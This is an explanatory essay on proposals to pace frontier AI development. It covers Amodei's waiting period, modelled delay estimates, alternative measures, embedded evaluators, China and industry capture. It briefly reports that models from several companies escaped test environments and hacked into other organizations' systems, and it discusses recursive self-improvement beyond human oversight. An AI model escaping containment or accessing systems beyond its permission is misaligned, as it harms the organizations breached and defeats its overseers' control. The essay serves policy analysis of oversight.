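Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period that covers all capabilities research for a fixed time. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that model builds the next, without people taking part or understanding what happens. AI companies already use AI for smaller jobs, such as writing code that filters data, so a ban on all AI assistance would be hard to draft and harder to obey. Because the waiting period applies to all capabilities research, no one has to decide which kinds of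 AI assistance are acceptable.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days for each new model, because research continues with the previous one. If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, researchers using the old model for 60 days would do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 20 days. Over six generations of models, the delay would add up to 120 days.

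Two analyses get results of about this size using a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much later AI would be able to do all AI research, and how much later it would be able to do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much later superintelligence would arrive.

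| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The estimates are uncertain, and because they come from the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They may also be too high for the law Amodei proposes. Lifland assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid such a rule by improving its models in many small steps.

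Even so, 126 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay for each day waited. At that rate, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months after every new model.

In Lifland's model, the delayed training run postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when it trains the model in January, it can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

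### Slowing research, releases or job losses

Governments could pace AI by limiting the speed of research, controlling when companies release models, or controlling how quickly employers replace workers with them, and each approach would address different harms.

| Measure | Harm it mainly addresses | How outsiders could check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a model does AI research | Oversight falling behind | Evaluators read company records | Anthropic, for 14 days |
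| Cap on computing power for AI research | Oversight falling behind | Count chips and audit their use | Proposal |
| Testing before release | Cyberattacks, help with weapons | Independent testers repeat the tests | Voluntary audits under the White House accord |
| Phased layoffs | Long waits for new jobs | Payroll records | Proposal |
| Temporary tax on automation | Long waits for new jobs | Tax records, if the law can define automation | Proposal |

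If a model can find software flaws, testing it before release can give defenders time to use it before attackers get access. But these tests come too late to prevent harm that starts inside a company. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed cases of models escaping test environments and getting into other organizations' systems. This is why Amodei now wants a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally. A White House plan to vet frontier models before release would also miss such harm unless it covered internal use.

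Limits on research could also give people time to prepare for misuse. In his introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the economist Noah Smith suggests better security around biology labs as one use of the time. As in the weapons example, an extra year would help only if someone used it to build defenses.

Slower AI research may do little for workers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a certain level of capability appear. This can delay a change without slowing it. If a model that can do most office work arrives four months late and firms then adopt it as quickly as they would have anyway, just as many people will wait for retraining, but four months later. Current models can already do much more than most firms use them for, so slower research would not protect a beginner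 looking for a programming job today.

Measures aimed at employers reach these workers more directly. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, suggested at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI layoffs might have to be phased in. He gave the example of truck drivers, who could lose their jobs all at once if vehicles began to drive themselves. An employer could instead switch to self-driving trucks as drivers retire, which would eliminate the same jobs but leave far fewer people looking for work at once.

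The harm that shows up most clearly in the payroll data so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people. A limit on layoffs wouldn't address this and could make it worse, since a firm that has to keep its existing staff has less reason to recruit. A temporary tax on automation would avoid this problem because it makes AI more expensive whether a firm uses it to replace an employee or to avoid hiring one. Lehr and Restrepo's results also favor such a tax over slowing technical progress as a way to help displaced workers. But the tax would be hard to apply to chatbots, which replace some workers and help others.

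### Can anyone check?

Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, as governments sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Huamani reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI has also agreed to admit them. They could see which model ran which experiment, which no outsider can learn from a finished product.

They would still have to make difficult judgments. Anthropic allows safety research during its 14-day wait, but a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for building the next one. A company can also restrict what evaluators examine and publish. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

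Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to rules that block models that lack adequate safety gains. He thinks arguments over whether a particular model is safe enough are unavoidable with current methods of assessing risk. A cap avoids some of these arguments because inspectors can count chips, although they would still need company records to know whether the chips were running experiments or answering customers' questions. Lifland does support government power to block models, since he trusts companies even less than governments to weigh the public's interests.

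The White House accord relies on weaker checks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it adds no legal duties. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his own, though an auditor who reviews a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company.

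The accord also doesn't settle who is qualified to do the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is still a good one when companies choose their own auditors.

### If China keeps going

Amodei still holds a version of the objection he made in January. He rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If the United States adopted a 60-day wait that delayed its companies by about four months, and China didn't slow down at all, that lead would shrink to between two and eight months. The extra year or two that Amodei would like would eliminate the lead.

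One reply is that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese developers train models on the outputs of American ones, and may steal American models and methods. If the American models are less capable, there is less to copy. The effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and would shrink as Chinese researchers made more discoveries of their own.

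Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and supports three bills in Congress that would impose them. Tighter controls could lengthen the US lead over China and allow a longer delay. They could also make China less willing to cooperate, though Amodei wants its cooperation too. So far the US and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help in an emergency but doesn't limit what either side builds.

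### Who gains from a speed limit?

Another objection is that the leading companies would write rules that keep them in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

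In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An exemption broad enough to let companies agree on the pace of research might also let them agree on prices or on which products to delay. If the government set limits, companies would have much less need for an exemption, because each could obey the law without making a deal with its rivals.

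A limit's design determines whether it protects the leaders. A waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models slows the leader most and gives others a chance to catch up. Audits and embedded evaluators may have the opposite effect, because a company with billions in revenue can afford them more easily than a new one. Amodei's proposal exempts companies far from the frontier, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it began to compete.

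In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes that the decision be made by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but the assembly would still need governments to enforce its decisions.

### Stored-up chips and limits that never end

A limit could also make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose the computing power that companies own doubles every year, and a government freezes for three years the amount they may use for AI research. If the companies keep buying chips, they will own eight times as much computing power when the freeze ends. They could then increase their use eightfold in one day instead of over three years. Institutions would have had more time to prepare, but would then face a much faster change than without the freeze.

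A government could avoid the jump by raising the cap in steps, as in the adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. The unused chips would still give companies a reason to demand a quicker rise and let any company that cheated get ahead quickly. Slowing the construction of data centers would avoid that problem but would also leave less computing power for hospitals and other customers. Short waits after each model carry less of this risk, because research continues throughout and little builds up.

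The opposite worry is that a limit would outlast its purpose. Amodei's proposed agency could lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait substantially, and officials may find it safer to extend a limit than to answer for an accident after lifting one. Congress could reduce this danger by making the limit expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it. Voluntary limits can end too early, because a company can drop them as soon as a competitor gets ahead.

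### Those who want a pause

Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants to stop the car, and he first thought Amodei was proposing to slow it to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a critical level, and all capabilities research stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 84 days.

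Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build very capable AI safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks it will take many years, much longer than the American lead, so no country can gain enough time by acting alone. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. If Lifland is right, one country pacing AI alone would mostly postpone the danger. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but he hasn't said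 what evidence would persuade him.

### What the companies have done since September

The executives' endorsement of a slowdown had little visible effect in the first weeks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes September 29, the day they signed the accord. OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. In a leaked investor prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

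On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those decisions are a reason to want outside checks, though they don't show that Altman broke a promise, because they came before he backed pacing. Altman also said OpenAI would postpone its own sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors.

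Anthropic released new frontier models in November, between Amodei's two essays. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding covers the period up to October, which is too early to judge the effect of his September call. The pause in releases that he announced on November 30 affects customers more than it affects Anthropic's researchers, who after two weeks can still use a new model to develop the next one.

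Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time to delay a training run when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if Lifland is right that the delay hardly affects when dangerous capabilities arrive, because a company can lose sales while its research continues. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, although other events could have contributed.

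Any law will have to wait for the new Congress. In a second post, Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and could veto a bill, so Anthropic's conduct may be the first test of pacing. Its delayed training run could also begin in January, though Amodei has said he might extend the delay. The embedded evaluators could report whether the company had made the security and alignment improvements it gave as its reason for waiting.
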